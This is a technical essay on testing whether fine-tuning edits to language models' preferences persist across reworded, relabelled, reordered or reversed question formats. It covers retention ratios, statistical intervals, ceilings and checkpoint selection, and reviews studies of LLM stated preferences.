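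Models may favour an option because of its label or its position. If they favour particular label tokens, changing the tokens should change the bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test in which models picked answers to legal exam questions after seeing only the options. Their bias depended mainly on position and less on the tokens. So if the full effect of fine-tuning remains after the labels are replaced with new symbols, that is weak evidence that the model's valuation has changed, unless the options were also reordered.

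If half of the trained effect comes from favouring the first option and half from favouring the letter A, changing only the place gives $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0$, and so does changing only the letter. Either zero alone might suggest that valuation accounts for half of the effect. Changing both gives −1, which shows that the effect is an artifact. This is a good reason to run all four cells of the two-by-two design.

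If the model learned only a habit tied to letters, the ratio should also be 0 for free-text answers. The ratio is harder to predict if the model learned to favour the first option, because the prompt still has to mention one outcome first. The developer should therefore ask the open question in both orders too.

Real results will rarely match these values exactly. If an unusual layout confuses the model, its answers will move closer to an even split, which turns a −1 into perhaps −0.6. The sign is better evidence than the size because confusion can shrink a real change in valuation but shouldn't reverse it, unless the model has misread the question.

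### Reversed scales

The same split works for ratings, measured in scale points. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model like parrots less. On the original 1-to-6 scale, the model with the sham edit rates parrots 4.5 on average and the edited model rates them 2.0, a shift of −2.5. When the numbers are reversed, so that 1 means "strongly agree", the raw averages are 2.5 for the sham edit and 3.0 for the real one, a shift of +0.5.

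Let $v$ be the shift due to valuation, measured in the direction of the original scale, and $n$ a learned pull towards certain numbers, here the low ones. Reversing the scale flips the sign of $v$ but leaves $n$ alone:

$$v + n = -2.5, \qquad -v + n = +0.5$$

Half the sum gives $n = -1.0$, and half the difference gives $v = -1.5$. The edit lowered the parrot's rating by 1.5 points by making the model value the parrot less, and by another point by teaching the model to give lower numbers.

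Recoded to the original scale, the reversed averages are 4.5 and 4.0, so the edit effect is −0.5 and retention is 20 per cent. The valuation share formula gives $(1 + 0.2)/2$, or 60 per cent, which matches 1.5 out of 2.5.

If an edit taught the model only to reply one point lower, the raw shift is −1.0 on both the original and reversed scales. Recoding the reversed scale changes its shift to +1.0, so retention is −1. Retention is also −1 if the unedited and edited models both ignore the reversed key, even when the edit has changed the valuation. The ratio therefore means little unless both models have passed the obvious items on the reversed scale.

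Adding the two effects works less well here than with log-odds, because ratings stop at 1 and 6. From a starting point of 4.5, a change in valuation and a learned habit of giving low numbers can together lower the rating by at most 3.5 points. If each alone would lower it by 2.5, their measured combined effect is 1.5 points smaller than their sum. The reversed scale leaves less room for a decrease, because the sham edit already averages 2.5 there. If the number habit alone lowers the original rating by 2.5 points, it could lower the raw answer on the reversed scale by only 1.5, and retention would be −0.6 instead of −1.

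### Allowing for format sensitivity

An effect can also shrink because the new format has lower format sensitivity, meaning that answers move less for the same difference in valuation. If one wording produces log-odds half as large as those from another for every pair of outcomes, a preference edit that changed valuation perfectly would retain only 50 per cent of its effect when tested with the first wording.

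In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Qwen3-8B's log-odds per unit of utility fell from 0.31 to 0.19 when Buchanan and Foster reworded their question in neutral language. Its estimated dislike of risk rose only from 0.0031 to 0.0036.

Statisticians face the same problem when they compare preferences across survey questions. *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), a study of battery swapping for electric cars, warns that coefficients for two outcomes measured on different scales cannot be compared directly. Ratios of effects on the same outcome can be compared across outcomes, because any scaling factor the effects share cancels.

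For a preference edit, the yardstick is a set of preferences that the edit did not target, such as the gap between $1,000 and a coffee mug. Let $G_f$ be the average size of these gaps in format $f$. The corrected retention ratio is

$$R_f^{*} = \frac{E_f / E_{\text{trained}}}{G_f / G_{\text{trained}}}$$

Suppose the parrot effect is 2.0 in the trained format and 0.9 with new wording, a raw retention of 45 per cent. The untargeted gaps average 4.0 in the trained format and 2.0 with the new wording, so the new wording halves gaps on average. A fully preserved change would therefore give an effect of 1.0, and the observed 0.9 is 90 per cent of that.

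The developer should use pairs whose gaps are about as large as the parrot effect, since a format may compress big differences more than small ones, and should show the model each pair in both orders. He should also fix the pairs in advance. If he picks them because their gaps looked large in the trained format, some of that size will be due to quirks of the trained wording. The gaps will then shrink in almost any new wording, so the expected effect will be too small and the corrected ratio will overstate how much of the edit's effect remains.

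The edit may also change the model's sensitivity. Buchanan and Foster's two edits of Llama 3.1 8B raised its log-odds per unit of utility from 0.04 to 0.72 and 1.00. If an edit only sharpens the model's answers in the trained format, so that the average gap grows from 4.0 in the sham edit to 6.0 in the edited model, a parrot that scores 1.0 in the sham edit will score 1.5 in the edited model, even though its standing relative to everything else is the same. The developer can correct for this by dividing each model's score by that model's own average gap in the same format before subtracting. Both models then score 0.25, and the apparent effect of 0.5 disappears.

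Dividing by the expected shrinkage leaves a ratio of zero unchanged and a negative ratio negative, so low sensitivity could explain only ratios between 0 and 1. Even for those, the correction assumes that one factor scales all preferences alike, which the untargeted pairs can test. If their gaps shrink by 10 per cent in some cases and 80 per cent in others, the average is a poor guide to how much the parrot preference should have shrunk.

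### Uncertainty from items and training runs

A retention ratio needs a confidence interval, and bootstrapping is the most flexible way to calculate one. The developer draws items at random, with replacement, to form a new set as large as the original, then recalculates the whole ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The developer draws all versions of an item together, because an item with a large effect in one format will often have a large effect in another.

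The measured effect depends on chance in fine-tuning as well as in the choice of items. A number called the seed sets random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training the same model repeatedly, changing only the seed. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, sampling error was about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), the scores of a model for Latin texts varied about as much across three training runs as across samples of test sentences. Neither study concerns preferences, but fine-tuning a model to change its preferences involves the same kind of randomness.

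The developer should train both the edited model and the sham edit with several seeds, and each round of the bootstrap should draw seeds as well as items. Averaging over the seeds first and then resampling only the items makes the interval too narrow. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies models trained with people's activity records, calculates the interval for one difference both ways. Averaging over the seeds gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds gave an interval from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports the result as null.

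With three seeds the bootstrap is still crude. One draw in nine picks the same run three times, and the estimated standard error of an average over the runs is about 18 per cent too small. When a developer pools several edits, for instance one for parrots and one for kayaks, the bootstrap should resample whole edits, keeping all the seeds of each edit together. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) do this with training configurations in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They also treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive rather than as proof of equality. Likewise, a retention interval that includes 1 doesn't prove that the effect survived in full.

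### Dividing by a small effect

Ratios behave badly when the denominator could be close to zero, and a weak edit has a small effect in the trained format. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method by the statistician E. C. Fieller. For any candidate ratio $\rho$, calculate the altered effect minus $\rho$ times the trained effect. If $\rho$ is the true ratio, the result should be zero apart from random error. The 95 per cent interval contains every $\rho$ for which

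$$\left| E_f - \rho E_{\text{trained}} \right| \le 1.96 \sqrt{\sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{f,\text{trained}} + \rho^2 \sigma_{\text{trained}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_{\text{trained}}$ are the standard errors of the two effects and $\sigma_{f,\text{trained}}$ is their covariance.

The earlier effects were 2.0 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.3. If their errors are independent, the retention ratio is 40 per cent, with an interval from 10 to 77 per cent. A weaker edit with effects of 0.5 and 0.2 and the same standard errors also has a ratio of 40 per cent, but Fieller's method excludes no value for it. This is because the trained effect of 0.5 could easily be zero, in which case there is no effect to retain.

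Simpler methods hide this because they always give a finite interval. These include the delta method, which approximates the ratio with a straight line, and the ordinary bootstrap. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) finds that delta-method intervals can miss the true ratio too often when the denominator is near zero, even in fairly large samples, and suggests that bootstrap intervals may be more trustworthy. In Franz's simulations, however, both methods failed near zero, and he cites a proof that any method which always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. He considers both methods safe when the standard error of the denominator is below a third of its value. The edit with an effect of 2.0 meets that condition, with a standard error of 15 per cent of the effect, but the edit with an effect of 0.5 does not,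 at 60 per cent. Leaving out the weak edits doesn't solve the problem, since the remaining intervals can be less reliable than their stated confidence.

Franz also warns against two shortcuts. The first is to calculate a ratio for each item and average the ratios. Suppose three items have trained effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.1, and each has an altered effect of 0.8. The ratio of the averages is 59 per cent, but the average of the ratios is 293 per cent, because the item with almost no trained effect has a ratio of 800 per cent. The second shortcut is to treat the trained effect as a known constant and count only the error in the altered effect.

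The developer can often check for an order artifact without calculating the ratio. If an edit only taught the model to favour the first slot, its effects in the two orders should be opposite and add up to zero. In the stronger example they add up to 2.8, with a standard error of 0.42. This is more than six standard errors from zero, which rules out a pure order artifact even though the interval for the ratio was wide. In the weaker example the sum is 0.7, which is too close to zero to rule one out.

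### Ceilings

When a model nearly always picks the parrot, it is hard to measure how strongly it prefers the parrot. The problem is worst when the logits are hidden and the developer has to sample answers. If all ten sampled answers name the parrot, the raw log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, which changes 10 to 0 into 10.5 to 0.5, or log-odds of 3.04. With ten samples, no item can score higher than that, however strongly the model prefers it.

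Suppose the sham-edited model has no preference, and the edited model's true log-odds are 4.0 in the trained format and 1.6 in an altered version, so true retention is 40 per cent. With ten samples per item, the trained score can't exceed 3.04, so measured retention is at least 53 per cent even if the altered score is accurate. The ceiling inflates retention when it limits the trained score and lowers it when it limits the altered score.

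Counting choices can also hide an order effect completely. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four models in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 per cent. Above that range, the models were right so often that the order made no visible difference. In a preference test, a parrot that wins every comparison in both orders has a retention ratio of 100 per cent by choice counts, even if swapping the order cuts its log-odds from 8 to 4. To detect such an effect, the developer can use logits if they're available, or pair the parrot with outcomes that the model likes about as much if they aren't.

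### Choosing a checkpoint in the trained format

Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals), and the developer usually keeps one. If the developer keeps the checkpoint with the largest effect in the trained format, part of that effect will be luck. To the extent that this luck is specific to the trained format, it inflates the denominator of the retention ratio but not the numerator. Retention then falls below 100 per cent even when the change in valuation carries over in full.

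Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of this error in a related setting, where models rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score best. Applied to checkpoints, it says that the effect of the best of $K$ is too large by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

where $s$ is the real spread between checkpoints, $e$ is the measurement error that they don't share, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. For 16 checkpoints $\kappa_K$ is about 1.77. With $s = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$, the overstatement is 0.32, so a true effect of 2.0 is measured as 2.32. If all of $e$ is specific to the trained format, an effect that carries over completely will show a retention ratio of 86 per cent. Successive checkpoints have similar errors, which makes $e$ smaller than it might look.

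In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Rescoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A developer can likewise choose the checkpoint on half of the training items and calculate retention on the other half. To see how large the bias is, Chang and colleagues suggest choosing the checkpoint on one half, scoring it on both, and taking the difference.

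Testing on fresh items doesn't help if the checkpoint was chosen by a measure that favours a real artifact. Suppose two checkpoints have each gained 1.4 in $v$, but the first has gained 0.6 in $a$ and the second 1.0. Their effects in the trained format are 2.0 and 2.4, so a developer who chooses by that effect keeps the second, which has the stronger order habit. It retains only 17 per cent of its effect on the swapped version, while the first retains 40 per cent. The average over both orders is 1.4 for each checkpoint, so it wouldn't favour either.

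The developer can also keep the last checkpoint instead of choosing one by its score. In Chang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, choosing by accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01 percentage points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Preference edits may behave differently, but a rule fixed before training avoids selecting a checkpoint because it scored well by chance.

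## Four readings of a shrunken effect

Suppose the parrot edit has a retention ratio of 40 per cent on a reworded question. Researchers disagree about what language models' answers to preference questions mean, so they would explain the missing 60 per cent differently. Training may have fitted the model to the original question format. The preference may have changed in full, with the new wording adding noise. The model may have no single valuation that an edit could change. Or the comparison may be uninformative, because only decisions show what a model values.

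Almost all of the evidence comes from unedited models, so applying it to the 40 per cent requires a further inference, which is easier to make for some of these accounts than for others.

### The edit fitted the format

The case for this reading comes from critics of giving opinion surveys to language models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All the models leaned towards the answer labelled A, even when it was not listed first. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one. When averaged over many different answer orders, the base models' responses came close to an even split on question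 after question, leaving little sign of any preference beyond the effects of format.

An even split may be a sensible answer to a question about sex or health insurance, though, because a model has neither. Instruction-tuned models also varied much more from question to question after the averaging than base models did, and preference edits usually start from instruction-tuned models.

Other early studies suggested the same thing. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that reversing the order of the answers shifted Llama 2 13B's choices about four times as much as spelling errors did. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular political questionnaire with 62 propositions, four degrees of agreement and no neutral answer. Later critics cite it as finding that a small change in phrasing can move a model's answers more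 than a difference in preference does.

Those later critics are Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025). *Randomness, Not Representation* gave five large instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with four-point scales from international opinion surveys. It varied whether the scale ran up or down, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the answer. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That benchmark is small, though, because countries' averages lie close together. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so a shift exceeds the benchmark if slightly more than a third of the answers move one step in the same direction. This is a large format effect, but the content of the questions could still matter too.

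Khan and colleagues also rechecked a well-known result from Mazeika and colleagues, who had calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with that option in the middle.

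They conclude that such answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". But Mazeika and colleagues had already written that a model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly, and that the preference shows only in the pattern of many choices. Both sides can therefore accept the new result. GPT-4o may have no preference until the format forces one, or it may have a slight preference that no longer shows once a neutral answer is available.

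One could extend this criticism to edits and argue that if a model's answers already depend heavily on layout, training on thousands of items with one layout can lower the loss by strengthening that dependence. The new answers would then disappear when the layout changes.

The surveys measured models' answers, but an edit effect is the difference between two models' answers, so any lean towards A that both models share cancels out. The criticism therefore applies to edits only if training on the changed answers also changed that lean, which surveys of unedited models can't show. Buchanan and Foster's early risk edit suggests that training can do this, since it left the model splitting its answers 70 to 30 between identical portfolios.

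This reading could become much less plausible if an edit trained only on lettered choices kept most of its effect in free-text replies, scored by coders who didn't know which model wrote them. A habit tied to letters, numbers or lists couldn't explain the effect that remained.

### A preference beneath the noise

Mazeika and colleagues argue instead that large models do have preferences, that any one question measures them imperfectly, and that averaging over versions of the question recovers them.

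Their main support is a set of robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They changed the question in five ways and fitted the utilities again each time:

- They translated it into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered the capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question.
- They replaced A and B with other pairs of labels, such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y.
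- They placed the question after long, unrelated software-engineering logs.

The utilities correlated highly across the versions, much more highly than randomly generated ones. None of the checks reversed a rating scale, and correlations don't measure strength.

The paper's interpretation of order effects as indifference also has some support. Utilities fitted to choices averaged over both orders predicted unseen choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. This doesn't establish indifference, because averaging would also improve the fit if a mechanical bias made the model choose the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o's choices between a car and money are better evidence, because the model gave the same letter in both orders only when neither option was clearly better.

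Two further findings don't depend on lettered answers. The first comes from linear probes, simple formulas trained to predict each outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The second comes from open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well short of perfect agreement, but a habit of answering with certain letters wouldn't produce it.

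On this reading, a complete change in valuation may still produce a retention ratio of 40 per cent because the altered question is noisier. In the Thurstonian model, a wording that makes every outcome's utility more variable weakens the preference for the parrot over the kayak without changing any mean, and it also weakens the preference for $1,000 over a coffee mug.

Mazeika and colleagues report their robustness checks only for the two unedited GPT models, although the same paper describes an edit of Llama 3.1 8B. Applying the results to edited models requires the big assumption that a preference from a short fine-tuning run is as robust as one acquired from an enormous range of text. A model encounters parrots and money in many kinds of sentences during pre-training, but an edit may use only one kind of sentence for its target outcome.

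The comparison with untargeted preferences tests this assumption. If the parrot effect falls to 40 per cent of its original size while untargeted preferences keep 90 per cent of theirs, general noise can't explain the drop.

### No single valuation

The idea that a question helps produce the preference it measures comes from psychology. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a near-certain win of $4 and a one-in-three chance of $16. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Slovic and Amos Tversky later attributed much of this reversal to the form of the answer. They argued that people give more weight to the size of the prize when setting a price, because both are sums of money.

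The reversals were systematic, which is why Slovic and others came to describe preferences as constructed during the questioning. Averaging somebody's choices with their prices mixes the results of two ways of weighing the same bets and doesn't reveal a truer preference. On this view, an edit to the parrot preference could have a strong effect on choices and a weak one on ratings without having failed. It would have changed how the model chooses, and there would be no further fact about how much the model values parrots.

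Chawla and colleagues propose a related account of language models, in which one model has several orderings. They found that model choices break the rules of a single scale, though this finding does not settle what should replace the scale. They asked seven open-weight models which joke was funnier, whom to sacrifice in a road accident, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each question had its own set of 50 items. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each set, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings.

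The authors then fitted a mixture model, which treats each answer as if the language model had first drawn one of up to five orderings and then chosen by it. If ordering $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, the effective number of orderings is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

This number equals 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally. A 90 to 10 split gives about 1.4. For the road accidents, it ranged from 1.0 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 in DeepSeek-R1 14B, and only Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering. In most cases, the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains on the accidents and the half-lives.

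Some of the orderings look like competing values. When fitted to human answers about the accidents, the mixture put 59 per cent of its weight on an ordering that protected children and pregnant women, and 26 per cent on one that protected doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the first.

But the factual questions also produced several orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings and forty-first in the one with the most weight. Inconsistent answers to a factual question aren't a conflict of values, and the paper describes them as structured confusion. A model could be confused about life with a parrot in the same way.

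The evidence for the mixture is also weaker than the evidence against a single scale. The mixture has no term for the wording or order of the question, so part of an "ordering" may be a format effect. In simulations, the fitting worked well for up to four orderings but less well for five, so estimates close to five are doubtful. The paper also acknowledges that it has no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

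If a model does have more than one preference ordering, a shrunken effect has a simple explanation. Suppose an edited model picks the parrot over the kayak 90 per cent of the time under one ordering and 30 per cent under another. It uses the first ordering in 80 per cent of answers in the trained format and 30 per cent with the new wording, so it picks the parrot 78 per cent of the time in the trained format and 48 per cent with the new wording. If the sham edit picks it half the time in both, the edit effect falls from 1.27 to −0.08, although neither ordering has changed. This explanation is conjecture, because Chawla and colleagues estimated one set of weights for all their wordings and edited none of their models.

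Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes but not the question. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. Starting from outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better variants of each, then screened the results, which left 100 ladders of seven steps. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, half in each order, using 16 configurations of models with and without reasoning.

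Models asked to compare two steps of the same ladder picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. They were less consistent when comparing steps with the fixed statements. They should have chosen a better step at least as often as a worse one, but this condition, called strict monotonicity, held in only 59.5 per cent of cases, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across configurations.

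These figures make the models look more erratic than they probably are. A ladder fails if there is even one small dip among its six upward steps. If dips were independent, an 8 per cent chance of one at each step would produce the average score. The lowest score came from a base model scored from its probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted. On average, the closest steadily rising curve still accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in win rates.

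The test is also lenient in that a flat line passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest but showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58 per cent of cases, the lowest figure of all. Part of its apparent coherence may come from responses that didn't vary with how good the outcome was.

The results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning (74.3 against 58.6 per cent) and without (54.1 against 41.3). Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7.

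Ajayi and colleagues therefore show that a model's preferences can be locally inconsistent while following a clear trend. They never varied the question format, so they don't show that it produces the preferences. They also didn't test edits, but their method would be easy to apply to them. A developer could write a series of descriptions ranging from a sick parrot to a healthy, talkative one, and check whether the edit strengthens the model's preference for all of them or only for the sentence used in training.

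The constructed-preference reading would be much less plausible if, after correcting for format sensitivity, an edit had the same effect on choices, ratings and free-text replies. It would also weaken if the differences between wordings were random and averaged out.

### Only decisions would show it

Economists who study revealed preferences infer what people value from what they do, especially when they have to give something up. Mazeika and colleagues also distinguish revealed from stated preferences, and describe their own method as mainly measuring stated preferences.

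From this point of view, the five altered versions are too similar, because they all ask for an opinion about a parrot and the answer never determines whether anyone gets one. A model that had learned to praise parrots whenever they came up could score near 1 on every version and still never spend any of a user's budget on one. A low ratio may also mislead, because an edit could change how the model spends a budget while barely changing its ratings. Researchers in this tradition would rather give the model a task in which its choice changes what happens next.

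Khan and colleagues come close to such a task with a hiring exercise. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in two opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 600 pairs across six cultural dimensions. Models then judged the letters, so they had to apply a value instead of declaring one, although the hiring was simulated.

It also shows that the format of a decision task can affect the results. Asking the models to compare two letters instead of rating each one separately significantly changed the results for three of the six dimensions. So did asking for reasons first, and so did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. A developer who replaced the altered versions with a single decision task could mistake a habit specific to that task for a valuation, just as with a single question format. The developer can address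 this by varying the decision task as well.

The exercise involved no edited models, so it can't show whether an edit whose effect persists in new formats would also change hiring decisions. This reading would be wrong about edits if the retention ratio reliably predicted, across many edits, how much the model's decisions changed. Format tests would then be a less laborious substitute for decision tasks.

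### Predictions for the altered versions

The table shows the retention ratios that the first three readings predict, after correction for format sensitivity.

| Altered version | The edit fitted the format | A preference beneath the noise | No single valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | −1 with swapped letters if the model favours one letter; 0 with new symbols if the habit needs A and B | Near 1, because the edited model and the sham edit share any label bias | Near 1, because the labels carry no information about the outcomes |
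| Reordered | −1 if the model favours a position; 1 if it gives the parrot's letter | Near 1, because the two models share any position bias | Usually near 1 |
| Reworded | Near 1 if the labels trigger the habit; near 0 if the exact question does | Near 1 on average over several wordings | Above or below 1, depending on which features of the outcomes the wording stresses |
| Reversed | −1 if the model favours certain numbers or always agrees | Near 1 if the model passes the obvious items | Near 1 with reversed numbers; different if the question asks what to avoid |
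| Open response | Near 0 | Near 1, apart from coding errors | Different from 1 in either direction, because explaining a choice can change it |

The fourth reading has no column because people who hold it don't expect any particular ratio in any of the five versions. They would be equally unimpressed whether every ratio was 1 or 0.

Relabelling and reordering expose simple habits well, but they do little to separate noise from constructed preferences. Rewording and open responses separate them better. If ten wordings give ratios scattered around 1, and ten more give a different scatter, noise is the simpler explanation. If every wording that mentions daily care lowers the parrot's ratio, and every wording that mentions company raises it, the question is helping to produce the preference.

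The untargeted preferences also provide evidence. If a new wording consistently strengthens certain ones and weakens others, that supports the constructed-preference reading.

More than one reading can be true of the same edit. Training might make the model value the parrot more and also teach it to favour the parrot's answer letter, and the new preference might be stronger in choices than in ratings.

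### Three questions of fact

Experiments can settle much of the disagreement, including whether a fine-tuned change in preferences appears only in the question format used for training. The critics of survey testing base their case on effects that collapse or reverse once the trigger is gone, and only tests on edited models can show how often that happens.

A real change in valuation might also shrink when the question format changes, so a ratio of 40 per cent is evidence of a format habit only if a real preference would have kept more than that. Preferences that a model had before any edit can supply this benchmark, so comparisons of formats on unedited models, such as Hung's, are directly useful.

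The last question is whether edits that persist across every format also change the model's decisions, which revealed-preference experiments can test. If they usually do, a developer can rely on the altered question formats for most purposes, but if they usually don't, even a ratio of 1 is weak evidence of how the model will act.

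## Whether fine-tuned changes stay in the format they were trained in

Testing whether a fine-tuned change stays in the format it was trained in requires fine-tuning a model, asking it the training questions again in another format, and comparing the two results. Liu and colleagues come closest to doing this for opinions. Their test of other question formats, which is in an appendix, matters more for changes to preferences than their main findings do.

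### Training on numbered survey questions

Liu and colleagues used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They kept questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with a high-school education or less, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They trained the model on half of each set, using 25 reworded variants of each question. The rewording left the answer options unchanged and in their original order, numbered from 1, and the model had to reply with a number.

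For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven training sets with identical prompts but different answers. The share of answers matching the first group's majority ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways. One used supervised fine-tuning alone, and the others added DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and strengthens those that score above the average of the batch.

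There was no sham edit, but because the prompts were the same throughout, a model trained on Republican answers can serve as the comparison for one trained on Democratic answers. The score is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model's likeliest answer matches the majority of each group. A score of 0.5 means no lean either way.

In the trained format, the effect was about as large as it could be. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the eleven training sets. The models also exaggerated the mix they were trained on. Agreement was 0.72 when 60 per cent of the training answers were Democratic, and 0.26 when 40 per cent were. Across the uneven mixtures, supervised fine-tuning overshot by an average of 13 to 17 percentage points and DPO followed by GRPO by 0.2 to 8.4,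 depending on the model and the pair of groups. Some of this overshoot comes from counting only the model's most likely answer, because a model that leans 60 to 40 on every question is then scored as giving the majority answer every time. When Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities, the overshoot shrank but didn't disappear, and it shrank most for supervised fine-tuning.

Each model was also tested on the half of the questions it hadn't trained on. The models still leaned towards the group they had been trained on, but less. The average distance from 0.5 was 30 to 37 points on the training questions and 9 to 26 points on the new ones. Llama kept only a quarter of its lean on education, while OLMo kept 72 per cent of its lean on party. These figures slightly overstate the lean on the new questions, because an absolute distance counts a random lean in either direction. The drop also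 isn't evidence about format, since only the questions changed.

The study's comparison between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning is between two trained formats. In a second round of experiments, the models wrote out their reasons before giving a number, and agreement followed the training mix roughly in proportion, without the overshoot. But these models had also been trained on written reasoning. For the supervised and DPO stages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told which answer to defend and wrote 60 to 120 words of reasons for each one. The study did not test models trained to answer directly by asking them to reason first.

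### The same models with other templates

In the appendix, Liu and colleagues tested the same trained models on the questions covered in training, using four new templates. They measured the difference between the highest and lowest agreement across the eleven mixtures.

| Template | Change from the trained format | Spread of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | Opens by asking which statement is closer to the model's own view | Within 0.15 of the trained format |
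| No right answer | Opens by saying that there is no right answer | Within 0.15 of the trained format |
| Letters | A, B, C instead of 1, 2, 3 | Smaller by 0.04 to 0.19 after supervised fine-tuning, and by 0.31 to 0.60 on other paths |
| Reversed list | Answers in the opposite order, still numbered from 1 upwards | Direction reversed in most cases |

(For the letters, the paper gives the larger range for "the other three paths", although there were four.)

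The spread can't exceed 1, so a fall of 0.31 to 0.60 removes at least 31 to 60 per cent of the effect. That is a substantial loss for a change that doesn't alter the wording of the question or its answers.

The most damaging result comes from reversing the list of answers. Suppose that on a four-point question most Democrats choose the answer numbered 1 and most Republicans choose the answer numbered 4. A model trained on Democratic answers replies 1. When the list is reversed, 1 labels the Republican answer, so a model that had learned the opinion would switch to 4. In most cases, the trained models instead behaved as if they had learned the number, so training on more Democratic answers led them to give more Republican answers in the test.

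The retention ratio is negative, but the agreement score can't give its exact size because it counts only the most likely answer. That answer can change sides like this only where the old slot influences the model more than the content does, so on most of the affected questions, less than half of the trained effect can have followed the opinion.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models learned preferences associated with the option labels. Their letter template complicates this conclusion for supervised fine-tuning, because most of the effect survived when A, B, C replaced 1, 2, 3. If a supervised model keeps its preference with letters but reverses it when the list is reversed, the simplest explanation is that it learned which position in the list to choose. With the other training paths, the digits seem to matter more. Reversing the answers while keeping each one's original number would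 separate the two explanations, but the appendix doesn't include that version.

An unrelated task gives independent evidence that the models learned a habit of choosing a particular answer slot. The researchers tested some of the trained Llama models on WinoGrande, in which a model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two words, numbered 1 and 2. The right answer was 1 for 51 per cent of the sentences, but the models chose it between 13 and 95 per cent of the time. Two models that had followed the same path towards opposite opinions on religion differed by 65 percentage points in how often they chose 1. Questions such as whether a laptop fits into a bag are unrelated to evangelical Protestantism, so the training must have taught the models something about the answer slots.

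This may have come from the religion questions. The evangelical answer had the higher number on 67 per cent of those used in training, and the models trained towards evangelical answers chose 1 less often on WinoGrande. This also casts some doubt on the spread to new questions. If the evangelical answer has the higher number equally often on the untrained religion questions, a model that always chose the higher number would agree with evangelicals about 67 per cent of the time, a lean of 17 points above 50 per cent. The average lean on those questions was 20 to 21 points. But always choosing the higher number can't explain the near-perfect agreement on the training questions, which must have required the models to learn which slot went with which question.

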